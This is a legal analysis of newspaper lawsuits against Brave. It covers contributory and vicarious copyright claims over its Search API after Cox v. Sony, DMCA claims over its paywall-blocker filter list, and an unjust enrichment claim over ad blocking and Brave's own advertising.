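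The newspapers amended their complaints on 20 March, and Perplexity renewed its request on 17 April. It argued in its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) that its software, like Cablevision's, only responds to users' commands. It pointed to the prompts behind the newspapers' examples, which asked, for example, for an article's first five paragraphs or the contents of a named story. Perplexity said the newspapers or their lawyers had probably written those prompts. It also said the newspapers had given specific examples for only 11 of the millions of works in the two suits.

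The newspapers replied on 15 May that Perplexity could not blame users for the output of a system it had built with copied news, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster had similarly argued in their own suit that Perplexity copied sources and generated answers as parts of one process, according to MLex's *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright claims against Perplexity* (2025).

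News coverage up to early December does not appear to report a ruling on the Times and Tribune motion. Perplexity has since made the same argument against CNN, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

Perplexity has some reason for optimism because Preska dismissed a direct infringement claim against an online marketplace in 2019 for lack of volitional conduct. But a marketplace mostly displays what its sellers post, and Perplexity's software finds the articles itself. Judges have let direct infringement claims over AI answers proceed against OpenAI and Cohere, though Perplexity notes that the judge in the OpenAI case did not have the volitional conduct argument before him.

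A win for Perplexity would only partly help Brave. Perplexity did not ask Preska to dismiss the claim about crawling and indexing, so her ruling would probably not affect the equivalent claim against Brave. Perplexity also told her that its product is not designed to reproduce sources verbatim. Brave can hardly say that about LLM Context, which it built to send customers passages from web pages.

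### What would show that Brave intended infringement

The contributory claim became much harder to win on 25 March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers downloaded pirated music. Over about two years, Cox received 163,148 infringement notices but cut off only 32 subscribers for infringing. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

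The Supreme Court threw out the contributory infringement verdict. It held that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", so knowing that customers infringe and failing to stop them is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it. A provider induces infringement by actively encouraging it, as the file-sharing company Grokster did when it courted former Napster users. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

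All nine justices agreed that Cox should win on this claim, but Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

Before *Cox*, courts in New York could hold a company liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. The Times says it repeatedly asked Brave to stop using its articles, which would have been useful evidence under that test. The law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the Supreme Court "seemingly rejected" the old standard. The newspapers sued Brave seven months after *Cox*, so their lawyers presumably knew that supplying customers with the means to infringe would no longer be enough to make Brave liable.

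The newspapers are unlikely to prove that Brave tailored the Search API to infringement. Customers can use it to find links, check facts and read government pages. News Corp emphasised that Brave sold its "Data for AI" service mainly to AI companies, but that does not necessarily mean Brave designed the service for infringement. The newspapers could ask the judge to consider only the long excerpts, though even those include text that anyone may reuse, such as Wikipedia articles.

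Inducement is more promising. Brave advertised the API for "training and grounding", publicised Anthropic's use of it to train Claude 2, and charged extra for permission to store results. This encouraged customers to copy text. But it encouraged infringement only if their copying was unlawful, and Brave could say it believed AI training was fair use.

Brave's private sales messages might settle whether it induced customers to copy. An email offering the API as a way to get Times articles without paying for a licence would be strong evidence of inducement. So would a demonstration that showed a customer how to extract complete newspaper stories.

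Brave can point to its FAQ, which warned customers that they were getting no rights to third-party content. Cox's contracts prohibited infringement too, but Cox had also warned and suspended subscribers, and the Supreme Court counted those steps in its favour. There is no report that Brave took similar action against an AI customer.

However, Brave might not get the inducement claim dismissed at the start. In the Cohere case, Judge McMahon also let the publishers pursue an inducement claim, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). According to Perplexity, the publishers alleged that Cohere had promoted its product as a way to get news. Perplexity argues that such advertising does not amount to encouraging infringement. McMahon ruled before *Cox*, but *Cox* left inducement liability in place, so the newspapers can still cite her decision.

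### Whether Brave profits from infringement and can stop it

*Cox* did not change the test for vicarious liability. An appeals court had already rejected the vicarious liability claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, so Cox did not profit directly from piracy. A New York trial judge reasoned similarly in *White v. DistroKid* (2024), which involved a music distribution service whose fees did not depend on whether users uploaded infringing songs.

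Brave's per-response pricing helps the newspapers' case more than a flat fee would. At the public price, Brave earns half a cent for each API response, including any that contains a Tribune story. But a customer pays the same half cent for a page of weather data. The newspapers would have a stronger argument if they could show that customers chose Brave partly to get newspaper text.

The old storage-rights plan might provide the most direct link between Brave and an AI company's copying. If the company infringed by keeping articles, the premium it paid Brave for permission to keep them was arguably payment for the infringement.

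The newspapers must also prove that Brave could supervise its customers. Brave can shorten excerpts, leave a newspaper out of the index or cancel a customer's account, and it allegedly removed News Corp's sites in 2025. But unlike a venue owner, who can hear the band and stop the show, Brave cannot see what Anthropic does with an article after delivering it and can only refuse the next request. With "Zero Data Retention", Brave does not keep a record of the query either.

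Brave has far more control over Ask Brave, since it runs the system that writes the answer. Brave's profit is less obvious, because the reader does not pay for the copied article. The newspapers would have to show that such copies attract people to Brave Search, where Brave sells advertising. They might not need this claim, since the facts that establish Brave's control would also help show that Brave itself made the copy.

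### Why the AI company's own use matters

Brave can be secondarily liable only if someone else infringed. The newspapers therefore have to prove what an AI company or a reader did and that it was infringement.

Liability could depend on how the bus-fare story is used. If an AI company's chatbot repeats most of the story, the company or its user has probably infringed. If the chatbot gives only the fare, the company has a much better fair use defence. If the company trains a model on the story, the result depends on unsettled law. A ruling that training is fair use would defeat the secondary claims based on training, but it would not excuse Brave's own copying.

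*Cartoon Network* may give some AI companies another defence. Cablevision's system held small pieces of each programme for no more than 1.2 seconds while processing them, and the Second Circuit ruled that this was too brief to count as copying. An AI company could argue the same if it holds an article only while a model writes an answer. That argument is harder to make when the company holds a complete article for several seconds, and a company that logs its model's inputs keeps a lasting copy.

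The newspapers' tests are also weaker evidence here than for the direct claim, because the Times cannot infringe its own copyright. Perplexity also raised this problem, saying the newspapers had identified no other user who obtained infringing copies.

If Brave relies on the volitional conduct rule, it will be arguing that its customers made the copies. That would be awkward because those customers pay Brave, and it would give the newspapers part of what they need for the secondary claims. The strategy could still work, because Brave would not be liable for a copy made by a customer unless the newspapers prove either Brave's intent or both its control and direct profit.

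### Why the newspapers sued only Brave

The newspapers do not appear to have explained publicly why they left out the five AI companies. One likely reason is that they do not yet know which articles each company received. They could learn this from Brave's records, then add defendants or file new suits. An order against Brave would also cut off several customers at once.

The Times has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft since 2023 and is already suing Perplexity in a separate case (Axios, *NYT sues Perplexity for copyright infringement*, 2025). Suing Perplexity again over the same articles would add little.

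A suit against Anthropic over Claude 2 might come too late, because copyright owners have three years to sue and Anthropic released the model in July 2023. Federal courts in New York usually count the three years from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it, so the parties could argue about when the newspapers should have noticed Brave's blog post.

The alleged customers have said very little about Brave, and Cohere and Mistral do not appear to have commented publicly on the suits. Bloomberg Government reported that Dwyer, the Perplexity spokesman who complained of "disinformation", answered CNN's suit in May by saying "You can't copyright facts". That is correct, but it does not address the copying of complete articles.

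### Whether buying from Brave protects an AI company

Stanciuc quoted Lieberman, the newspapers' lawyer, as saying, "Buying stolen goods secondhand doesn't make them legitimate." The comparison is only partly right, because copyright law does not generally make it unlawful to receive or read an infringing copy. But an AI company that stores an article, trains on it or shows long passages to users does its own copying. It needs a licence or a legal defence, and buying the text from Brave provides neither.

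An honest belief that the text was lawful would not defeat a direct infringement claim, but it could reduce the damages. Brave's customers may have trouble claiming that belief, given the warning in Brave's FAQ.

Reddit accused Perplexity of using SerpApi to get Reddit posts from Google's search results, despite Google's barriers to automated access. Perplexity replied that Reddit could not sue it for merely buying scraped data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). In July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case continue against both Perplexity and SerpApi, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). He decided only that Reddit could pursue its claims, which concern circumvention of Google's barriers rather than copyright infringement.

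The Times and Tribune suits against Perplexity may answer the question more directly. The newspapers' amended complaints, as quoted in Perplexity's April brief, allege that Perplexity copied their work partly by "accessing and using third-party indices and databases". The quoted passage does not name Brave, but the Brave Index could be one of those sources if Perplexity was a Brave customer. Perplexity denies the claim but has not asked Preska to dismiss it, so she may have to decide whether an AI company infringes when it takes a newspaper's articles from another company's index.

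## The browser's paywall blocker and the DMCA claim

The fourth count concerns Brave's browser, not its search index. The DMCA prohibits bypassing technical barriers to copyrighted works or supplying tools for doing so. The newspapers have a good case that Brave supplies and advertises such a tool, but they will have a harder time showing that the paywalls it bypasses count as barriers under the Act.

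### What the setting does

According to Bot Mutiny, the Daily News publishers' complaint says the setting is called "Paywall blocker" and that Brave promotes it as a way to "Bypass Paywalls". The Verge, as quoted by Slashdot, says Brave also promotes the setting as giving access to "hundreds of top publishers".

The blocker appears to be a filter list, a set of rules about which parts of a page the browser should not load or show. Browsers use similar lists to block advertisements. If a rule stops the browser from running the program that hides a subscriber-only article, the reader can see the text. The list works only on the reader's computer, so it cannot reveal text that the newspaper's server never sent.

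The setting is probably off by default, since Rijo describes it as one that users switch on. Similarly, Brave's help page says users can enable extra filter lists, and Brave's *Custom filter list subscriptions* calls the feature for adding outside lists "completely optional". Both statements are about filter lists in general.

On Brave's forum, a user called Biskana asked about the list "Bypass Paywalls Clean Filters", which is probably the one the newspapers mean. Another user, Saoiray, replied that it "pretty much doesn't work well anymore" because companies had taken legal action against its maintainers. Neither user spoke for Brave. If the list no longer gets past the newspapers' paywalls, the newspapers will find it harder to show that they lost subscribers because of it. But the DMCA can apply to a tool because of its design or marketing, even if the tool works badly.

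### Whether Brave or its users must have acted

The newspapers rely on two bans in section 1201(a).

The DMCA's circumvention ban, section 1201(a)(1)(A), applies to the person who bypasses a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumvention means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority.

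The trafficking ban, section 1201(a)(2), applies to anyone who makes, offers or provides a tool for circumvention. The newspapers need to prove only one of these:

- The tool's main purpose, by design, is circumvention.
- The tool has little commercially significant use apart from circumvention.
- The supplier markets the tool for circumvention.

When a non-subscriber switches on the blocker and reads the bus-fare story, the reader is most obviously the one circumventing the paywall. The newspapers could argue that Brave circumvents it too, because its software blocks the paywall. Brave could reply that the reader chose the setting and the page, and that the software runs on the reader's computer.

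Brave could also argue that it is not responsible for what its users do. Perplexity made a similar argument in the Reddit case, Bloomberg Law reported, claiming that the circumvention ban carries no secondary liability. Judge Engelmayer still found it plausible that the scraping company SerpApi sold a tool to defeat Google's access controls and that Perplexity paid to use it, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit’s DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026).

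Rijo describes this count as directed at the paywall blocker. By contrast, if Brave's crawler bypassed a paywall to fill the Brave Index, Brave would have circumvented it without any reader's help.

The trafficking ban suits the newspapers' accusation much better because they do not have to prove that Brave itself opened an article. They also do not have to prove that Brave intended readers to infringe copyright, a requirement of the contributory claim after *Cox*.

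The ban covers any "component, or part thereof", so the judge can consider the list separately from the browser. Brave promotes the list as a way to "Bypass Paywalls", which makes its purpose obvious. Arguing that the browser has many lawful uses, or that other people maintain the list, would therefore not help Brave much.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit took a broad view of trafficking. It upheld an order barring the hacker magazine *2600* from posting a program for decrypting DVDs or knowingly linking to other sites that offered it. Brave goes further than linking if it includes the list in its own browser.

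### Does a paywall in the browser control access?

Both bans apply only if the paywall "effectively controls access" to the article. Under the Act, a measure does this if reaching the work normally "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment" that the copyright owner has authorised.

A paywall that the server enforces should easily meet this definition. The Tribune's server sends the article only after the reader supplies a password, which is information the reader applies with the Tribune's permission. A filter list cannot open that kind of paywall, but it can open one that runs in the reader's browser, where it is much less clear that anything controls access.

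The newspapers' best argument starts with the DMCA's phrase "in the ordinary course of its operation". A reader with an ordinary browser sees the subscription notice and must log in to get past it. The blocker deactivates that paywall in the normal sense of the word. A paywall does not have to be hard to defeat, because the DMCA would achieve little if it protected only measures that nobody could bypass.

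A New York trial judge accepted similar reasoning in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), which the Second Circuit upheld in *Corley*. The judge rejected the defendants' argument that DVD encryption was too weak to be effective.

Brave's best argument rests on the word "requires". A DVD's contents stay scrambled until a player decrypts them, but if the Tribune's paywall runs in the browser, the story's text arrives in readable form. A browser that does not run the paywall program can then display the text without a password, so reading the story does not strictly require one.

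Brave can cite *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), in which an appeals court considered a security check in Lexmark's printers. Anyone who bought a printer could read its software directly from the memory without passing the check. The court held that the DMCA's circumvention ban does not cover a measure that "restricts one form of access but leaves another route wide open". It compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front.

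*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) is even closer, because part of the work was on the user's own computer. A company sold a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, and Blizzard, the game's maker, had software to detect such programs. A California-based appeals court held that the detection software controlled access to the live game, which depended on Blizzard's server, but not to the code, graphics and sounds on a player's computer, which players could reach without connecting to the server.

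The newspapers can reply that these customers had bought the printer or the game, while a non-subscriber has bought nothing. They can also argue that the other route is less open than it seems, since few readers know how to stop a page from running its programs. But Brave has the better argument when the server sends everyone the complete text in readable form. *Lexmark* and *MDY* do not bind the New York court, and no published American ruling appears to settle the question for newspaper paywalls.

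If Brave's list gets around a free-article limit only by making a returning reader look like a new one, Brave could argue that the reader went through the paywall as the newspaper designed it. It could cite *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), in which a New York trial judge held that using someone else's password was not circumvention, because the user went through the barrier in the normal way. The newspapers could answer that the reader defeated the part of the paywall that counts articles.

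News coverage does not appear to explain how each plaintiff's paywall works. Each newspaper could show how its own works by loading the same articles without a subscription, once with the blocker on and again with it off, and recording what its servers sent each time. The results might differ among the four papers, so one could win the DMCA claim while another lost it.

### Rulings on robots.txt and anti-bot systems

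Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, accused OpenAI of violating the circumvention ban by ignoring its robots.txt files. Judge Stein rejected the claim in December 2025 (Stein, 2025, *Opinion & Order*). He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, because a crawler can load the page simply by disregarding the request. He also held that ignoring the file was not circumvention, which requires an action that disables the measure.

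Ziff Davis then proposed a new complaint, alleging that reputable companies build their crawlers to obey robots.txt automatically and that OpenAI had deliberately changed its crawler to stop obeying. Three days after the first decision, Stein's second *Opinion & Order* (2025) rejected that version because robots.txt works only if the crawler's maker chooses to follow it. These rulings may explain why the newspapers directed this count at Brave's browser rather than its crawler. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that scrapers could cite the first decision to argue that robots.txt is "legally irrelevant".

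Brave could argue that a paywall program is also just a request, since it works only if the browser runs it. Most browsers run these programs automatically, but Stein was not persuaded when Ziff Davis made the same point about reputable crawlers.

The comparison is imperfect because a paywall stops most readers unless somebody disables it, while a robots.txt file stops only crawlers programmed to obey it. The blocker also takes the kind of action that Stein found missing in OpenAI's case.

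The newspapers could cite *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), in which a Pennsylvania judge treated a robots.txt file as an access control. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, followed the file and blocked users from viewing the pages it covered. Stein distinguished the case because the file there prevented people from viewing the pages, which a working paywall also does.

The Reddit case gives the newspapers more recent support. It concerned SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated software out of its search results. SearchGuard uses small tests, some of which run in the visitor's browser, to distinguish people from bots, according to internetcases. Engelmayer treated SearchGuard as an access control even though people can read the results freely, and he let Reddit's trafficking claim continue. SerpApi had not disputed that its tool met the Act's test for design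 or marketing, Loeb & Loeb reports.

SearchGuard resembles a paywall because it lets in only permitted visitors. But it stops bots before they receive the search results, whereas the paywall blocker works on text the newspaper has already sent.

| Measure | What happens if the visitor's software ignores it | Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | The film stays scrambled | Access control |
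| SearchGuard | Google withholds the results | Access control, on the facts Reddit alleged |
| robots.txt | The page loads normally | Usually not an access control |
| Paywall on the server | The full article never arrives | Apparently no direct ruling, but probably an access control |
| Paywall in the browser | The full article may appear | Apparently no direct ruling |

Less than two weeks before the Reddit ruling, another judge dismissed Google's claim against SerpApi. According to Search Engine World's *Reddit’s DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google’s Earlier Loss*, the judge questioned whether Google could use the DMCA to protect search results that consisted largely of public facts and other people's material. The newspapers should not have this problem with articles they own and put behind paywalls.

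### The YouTube cases and the pending appeal

Record companies have brought similar claims against the AI music companies Udio and Suno for allegedly downloading songs from YouTube. YouTube scrambles the addresses of its media files with a changing code, or "rolling cipher". The defendants say the cipher is a copy control, because anybody can watch the videos and the cipher only makes them hard to download. Bypassing a copy control does not violate section 1201, although supplying a tool to do so can.

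Both judges let the claims go ahead. In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Hellerstein (2026), of the New York court that will hear the Brave cases, said he could not classify the cipher without more evidence about how it works. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, Saylor (2026) reached a similar conclusion in Massachusetts and added that a measure can control access without keeping everybody out.

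The newspapers have an easier argument on this point than the record companies, because a paywall restricts reading itself. The two decisions suggest that Brave may not get the count dismissed before discovery. Brave would have a better chance of dismissal if the complaints describe the paywalls as programs that hide text the sites have already sent, because Ziff Davis lost based on its own description of robots.txt.

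The Second Circuit could give more guidance in *Yout v. RIAA*. Yout makes software for saving YouTube videos, and in 2020 it asked a Connecticut court to declare that the software did not violate section 1201. The judge ruled against Yout in 2022, finding that YouTube effectively controlled access even though a user could download the files in ordinary Chrome by changing a value in a web address.

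The Second Circuit heard Yout's appeal in February 2024, according to Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*. It was still pending in May 2026, when Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* counted more than 20 suits over automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data. In August, Saylor cited no decision from the appeals court.

A Second Circuit decision would bind the judge in the Brave cases. If the court agrees with the Connecticut judge, the newspapers could argue that a barrier counts as an access control even when an ordinary browser can get past it. A ruling for Yout would help Brave most if the court held that files any browser can reach have no effective access control. It would help less if the court relied on YouTube's videos being free to watch, since the newspapers charge for their articles.

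### Why fair use may not defeat the claim

A person can violate section 1201 without infringing any copyright. The DMCA preserves fair use as a defence to infringement but does not expressly make it a defence to circumvention. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit explained that the DMCA "targets the circumvention of digital walls guarding copyrighted material", not what people do with the material afterwards.

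If a non-subscriber uses the blocker to read the bus-fare story and quotes one sentence in a review of the Tribune's reporting, the quotation could easily be fair use. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, the reader might still have violated the circumvention ban by getting past the paywall, and Brave might have violated the trafficking ban by supplying the blocker.

The *Corley* defendants argued that this result unconstitutionally restricted fair use. The court disagreed, partly because people could still comment on films, quote their dialogue or record parts of them from a screen. It held that fair use does not guarantee access to a work in the most convenient form. Similarly, Brave's users can discuss a news story without using the blocker to read it.

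Brave's best argument for bringing fair use back into this count is that section 1201 covers only circumvention with some connection to copyright infringement. Appeals courts disagree on this point. The Federal Circuit required such a connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage door remotes, but the court in *MDY* did not. Engelmayer left the question open because he found a sufficient connection in Reddit's case.

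If the judge required a connection between bypassing the paywall and copyright infringement, Brave could argue that a person who reads an article at home doesn't infringe copyright. The newspapers would probably respond that Brave's browser makes or delivers unlicensed copies, which is part of their direct infringement claim. A ruling against the newspapers on that claim could also weaken their DMCA claim.

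Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the DMCA's circumvention ban, but not from its trafficking ban. None of the current exemptions appears to cover ordinary reading of subscription news.

If the judge does not require a connection to infringement, Brave could lose the DMCA claim even if it wins every copying claim. The newspapers could recover separate DMCA damages and ask for an order against the blocker. Brave could obey that order by removing one browser setting and continue running its search engine and selling the Search API.

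## Ad replacement and the unjust enrichment claim

The fifth count concerns the money Brave earns from its own ads while its browser blocks the newspapers' ads. New York law sometimes makes a company give up money it gained at someone else's expense. But the newspapers' chances depend heavily on where Brave's ads appear, which news reports about the complaints don't make clear.

### How Brave blocks ads and sells its own

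When a reader opens the bus-fare story in an ordinary browser, the Tribune's page arrives with empty slots for ads. Programs on the page contact advertising companies, which usually hold an automatic auction for each slot in a fraction of a second. The winner's ad loads, and the newspaper gets part of what the winning advertiser pays.

Brave's browser stops this before the auction starts. Its blocking feature, Shields, is on by default. Shields compares each address the page tries to contact with lists of known advertising and tracking services, and blocks the requests that match. It can also hide the blank box where the ad would have gone. The Tribune still delivers its story, but no advertiser pays for the slot. By default, Shields mainly targets ads from outside companies, and a stricter optional setting also targets ads that a website serves itself.

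Brave sells its own ads in other places. By 2025 these included sponsored images on the new-tab page, pop-up notifications, ads in the browser's news feed and text ads on Brave Search. Users who join an optional programme called Brave Rewards get a share of the revenue from the ads they see, paid in a cryptocurrency called the Basic Attention Token. Brave has advertised this share as 70%. Other users see some of the same ads and receive nothing.

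None of these ads appears on a newspaper's page. "Replacing" an ad can mean putting Brave's ad into the slot on the Tribune's page, or blocking the Tribune's ad and showing the reader a different one elsewhere in the browser. The Tribune loses the same amount either way, but Brave would earn money directly from the Tribune's page only if its ad were in the slot.

### The 2016 plan to fill the slots

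In January 2016, Brave announced a plan for its new browser to remove ads from websites and put its own in the "now-empty slots", as Computerworld, quoted in eTeknix's *US Newspapers Threaten Legal Action Against Brave Browser Over Ad Blocking*, called them.

Brave offered publishers 55% of the income, according to Motherboard, and users about 15%, according to Android Authority's *Brave browser's plan to improve ads gets it in trouble* (2016). News Corp says Brave would have kept 15% and given its advertising partners another 15%. It also says Brave would have paid publishers and users in Bitcoin, and that publishers had never agreed to this.

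On 7 April 2016, 17 publishers of more than 1,200 newspapers sent Brave a cease-and-desist letter. The signatories included the Times and Tribune Publishing, which then owned the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel. They called Brave's plan to replace their ads "indistinguishable from a plan to steal our content", as Poynter (2016) reported. They threatened claims for copyright infringement, unfair competition, misappropriation, breach of contract and unauthorised access to their websites. They also said their industry spent more than $5 billion a year on reporting in the United States, and that Brave's payments could not make up for losing their own advertising.

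Brave replied that browsers do not republish the pages they display, according to Cryptonewz (2016). It said it would replace only third-party ads, and pointed out that such ads had recently carried malicious software onto the websites of the Times and the BBC. It also said publishers' problems with ad blockers had started long before Brave existed.

Brave was right that a browser showing a page to one reader is very different from a website publishing it. But even if Brave replaced only third-party ads, as it promised, it would still be replacing ads that help pay for the reporting, because newspapers sell much of their online advertising through outside companies.

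The publishers do not appear to have sued over the plan, so no court decided whether it was lawful. In its July 2026 pleading against Brave, News Corp alleged only on information and belief that Brave "no longer operates its ad-replacement scheme" and that Brave stopped in response to the letter. The pleading is still fairly good evidence that the scheme had ended, because News Corp was trying to show a pattern of misconduct and would have had good reason to say that Brave was still replacing ads.

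### What the newspapers say Brave does now

Rijo describes the new claim in several ways, including that Brave blocks publishers' ads and sells its own, and that it profits from advertising "it substitutes for theirs". Bot Mutiny, which read the first 12 pages of the Daily News publishers' complaint, says the publishers object to the browser blocking ads on their sites. It cites TechCrunch as reporting that the Times's suit targets the ad practice too. None of these accounts quotes an allegation that Brave puts ads on the newspapers' own pages.

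The newspapers are much more likely to mean that Brave blocks their ads and sells other ads elsewhere than that it fills the ad slots on their pages. The first reading matches the ads Brave is known to sell and agrees with News Corp's account, which the second would contradict. Brave could also hardly hide ads on a newspaper's own pages from the newspaper.

The newspapers could settle this by opening a sample of their articles in Brave, on phones and computers, with Brave Rewards switched on and off. If an ad sold by Brave appeared on the page, their case would be much stronger.

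### Applying the New York test to one page view

In *Mandarin Trading v. Wildenstein* (2011), New York's highest court said a plaintiff must show that the defendant gained something, that the gain came at the plaintiff's expense, and that "equity and good conscience" do not allow the defendant to keep it.

Suppose a reader opens the bus-fare story in Brave, which blocks three ads that would each have earned the Tribune half a cent. Ten minutes later the reader opens a new tab and sees a sponsored image, for which a car company pays Brave one cent. At these invented prices, the Tribune has lost 1.5 cents and Brave has gained one cent, or 0.3 cents if the reader belongs to Brave Rewards and gets 70% of that payment.

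Brave's gain is easy to prove because the car company paid Brave. Brave could argue that the amount should exclude what it gave the reader and what it spent running the service.

It is much harder to show that the gain came at the Tribune's expense. The car company bought space on Brave's new-tab page, which the Tribune never owned. It might have bought the same ad even if the reader had visited a cooking website instead of the Tribune's. Blocking the Tribune's ads did not itself earn Brave anything.

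The newspapers' best answer is that ad blocking brings Brave the users whose attention it sells. A browser that removes ads is attractive only if people want to read the pages, and newspapers pay to produce some of those pages. This is a reasonable account of Brave's business, but the same argument would give every website with blocked ads a similar claim to the same revenue, so the newspapers would need a way to calculate their share.

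Brave's 2016 ad replacement plan would have made the unjust enrichment claim much easier to prove. A car company, for example, would have paid Brave to reach someone reading a Tribune story, in a slot the Tribune had set aside for its own advertisers. The Tribune's lost sale and Brave's sale would have involved the same reader, page and slot.

Fairness could favor either side. The newspapers can say that Brave takes away the income that pays for an article and then sells ads shown to the person reading it. Brave has known since 2016 that they object. Brave can say that readers never promised to look at ads, and that blocking them protects people from tracking and malicious software. Brave's argument justifies blocking ads better than it justifies keeping the revenue from its own, but Brave can fairly add that it needs some income to make a free browser.

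### Are Brave and the newspapers too far apart?

New York courts also reject unjust enrichment claims when the connection between the parties is too remote. In *Georgia Malone v. Rieder* (2012), a consulting firm prepared reports on properties for a developer. The developer allegedly sold the reports to a rival firm without paying for them, and the rival used them to earn a commission. New York's highest court dismissed the claim against the rival because the two firms had no dealings with each other, even though the rival allegedly knew who had written the reports.

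The ruling in *Georgia Malone* weakens the newspapers' claim. Brave knows who they are, but complaints and warning letters hardly amount to a business relationship. The connection is also weaker than in that case, where the rival made its money from the plaintiff's own reports. Brave's advertising money comes from companies that may never have considered the Tribune.

The newspapers can reply that Brave acts on their pages directly, with no developer in between. When someone opens one of their articles in Brave, the browser controls which parts of the page load. This connection is stronger than the one in *Georgia Malone*, though it explains the newspapers' loss more easily than Brave's gain.

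The Orlando Sentinel may have an extra problem if Brave persuades the judge to apply Florida law to the paper's claim. Florida's highest court held in 2017 that a plaintiff must have directly given the defendant a benefit. The Sentinel may not meet that requirement, because it gave its article to the reader and Brave's money came from the car company.

### Why the newspapers say copying is irrelevant

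The newspapers leave copying out of their unjust enrichment claim because section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Congress wanted one national copyright system. Without section 301, a newspaper that lost a copyright claim could bring the same complaint again under state law.

A court applying section 301 asks whether the work is of a kind that copyright covers, such as an article, and whether the state claim protects a right equivalent to one held by a copyright owner. Those rights include copying, adapting, distributing and publicly displaying the work. A state claim can survive if the plaintiff must prove something extra that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

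In *Briarpatch v. Phoenix Pictures* (2004), the Second Circuit held that section 301 barred an unjust enrichment claim, even though that claim required proof that the defendant profited and an ordinary infringement claim does not. The plaintiffs said they held rights in the novel *The Thin Red Line* and that others had profited by making it into a film without permission. The court reasoned that they were still complaining about an unauthorised adaptation.

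These newspapers recently lost claims under this rule. In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed state-law misappropriation claims by the Times and the Daily News publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft because the Copyright Act preempted them. The newspapers presumably drafted the Brave claim with that loss in mind.

The newspapers' wording will not decide the question, because judges look at what a plaintiff has to prove. If the newspapers used this count to recover Brave's API revenue, they would have to show that Brave sold their text, and the claim would almost certainly fail under *Briarpatch*. The same would be true of a claim to revenue from ads beside an Ask Brave answer if the objection were that the answer copied an article.

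The claim about blocked ads is different because copyright gives the Tribune control over copies of its bus-fare story, but no right to make readers see the ads around it. The Tribune usually doesn't own those ads either. In *Fox v. Dish* (2013), a California-based appeals court held that a television recorder's automatic skipping of commercials did not affect Fox's copyrights, because Fox owned the programmes but not the commercials.

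Brave can cite that ruling to show that skipping ads is lawful under copyright law, and the newspapers can cite it to show that their complaint about ads is not a copyright claim. The newspapers seem to have the better argument on preemption, provided that they limit the count to Brave's blocking their ads and selling others.

However, the limit makes it harder for the newspapers to meet the New York test. They will want to connect Brave's revenue to themselves by arguing that Brave uses their journalism to attract an audience for its ads. But the more they rely on this argument, the more their claim resembles a copyright claim. Without it, they have to explain why a newspaper should receive any money from an ad on Brave's new-tab page.

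Section 301 would probably also bar the newspapers' claim if they argue that Brave creates an altered version of their pages by removing the ads, because making an altered version of a work is one of the rights that copyright protects.

### User choice and lost revenue

Brave's most obvious objection is that users choose to block ads, since they install the browser and can turn Shields off for sites they want to support. Shields is on by default, which makes the choice less deliberate, but ad blocking is one of the main features Brave advertises, so most users probably expect it.

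A newspaper's website can often detect that a reader is blocking ads and ask them to stop or subscribe before it shows the article. Brave could argue that a newspaper that shows the article anyway has accepted the visit without the ad income. That argument is weaker if Brave's browser also blocks the programs that detect ad blocking.

Brave can also argue that its revenue is not money the newspapers would otherwise have earned. Many of its users would probably install another ad blocker if Brave disappeared, and the Tribune would still earn nothing from their visits. Not all companies that stopped advertising with Brave would move their budgets to newspapers, either. A company that buys text ads on Brave Search might be more likely to go to Google.

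This objection is good but incomplete, because courts measure unjust enrichment by the defendant's gain and not only by the plaintiff's loss. The newspapers need enough of a connection to show that Brave made the money at their expense, but they don't have to prove that the car company would have given its one cent to the Tribune. Surveys of why people chose Brave, and Brave's advice to advertisers about its audience, would help show how much ad blocking contributes to Brave's sales.

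The delay in suing could limit the claim. The letter shows that the Times knew about Brave's ad blocking by April 2016, more than ten years before it sued. New York allows three or six years to bring an unjust enrichment claim, depending on what the plaintiff asks for. The newspapers could try to treat each new blocked ad as a separate event. If that worked, they could still seek recent revenue, but not the earliest.

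Brave may also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post, but it also protects companies that provide tools for blocking material they or their users find objectionable. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a California-based appeals court applied that protection to security software that blocked an advertising program. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same court refused to protect a company accused of blocking a competitor's software for competitive reasons. Neither ruling binds the New York court, but the newspapers could cite *Enigma* and argue that Brave also blocks their ads to help sell its own.

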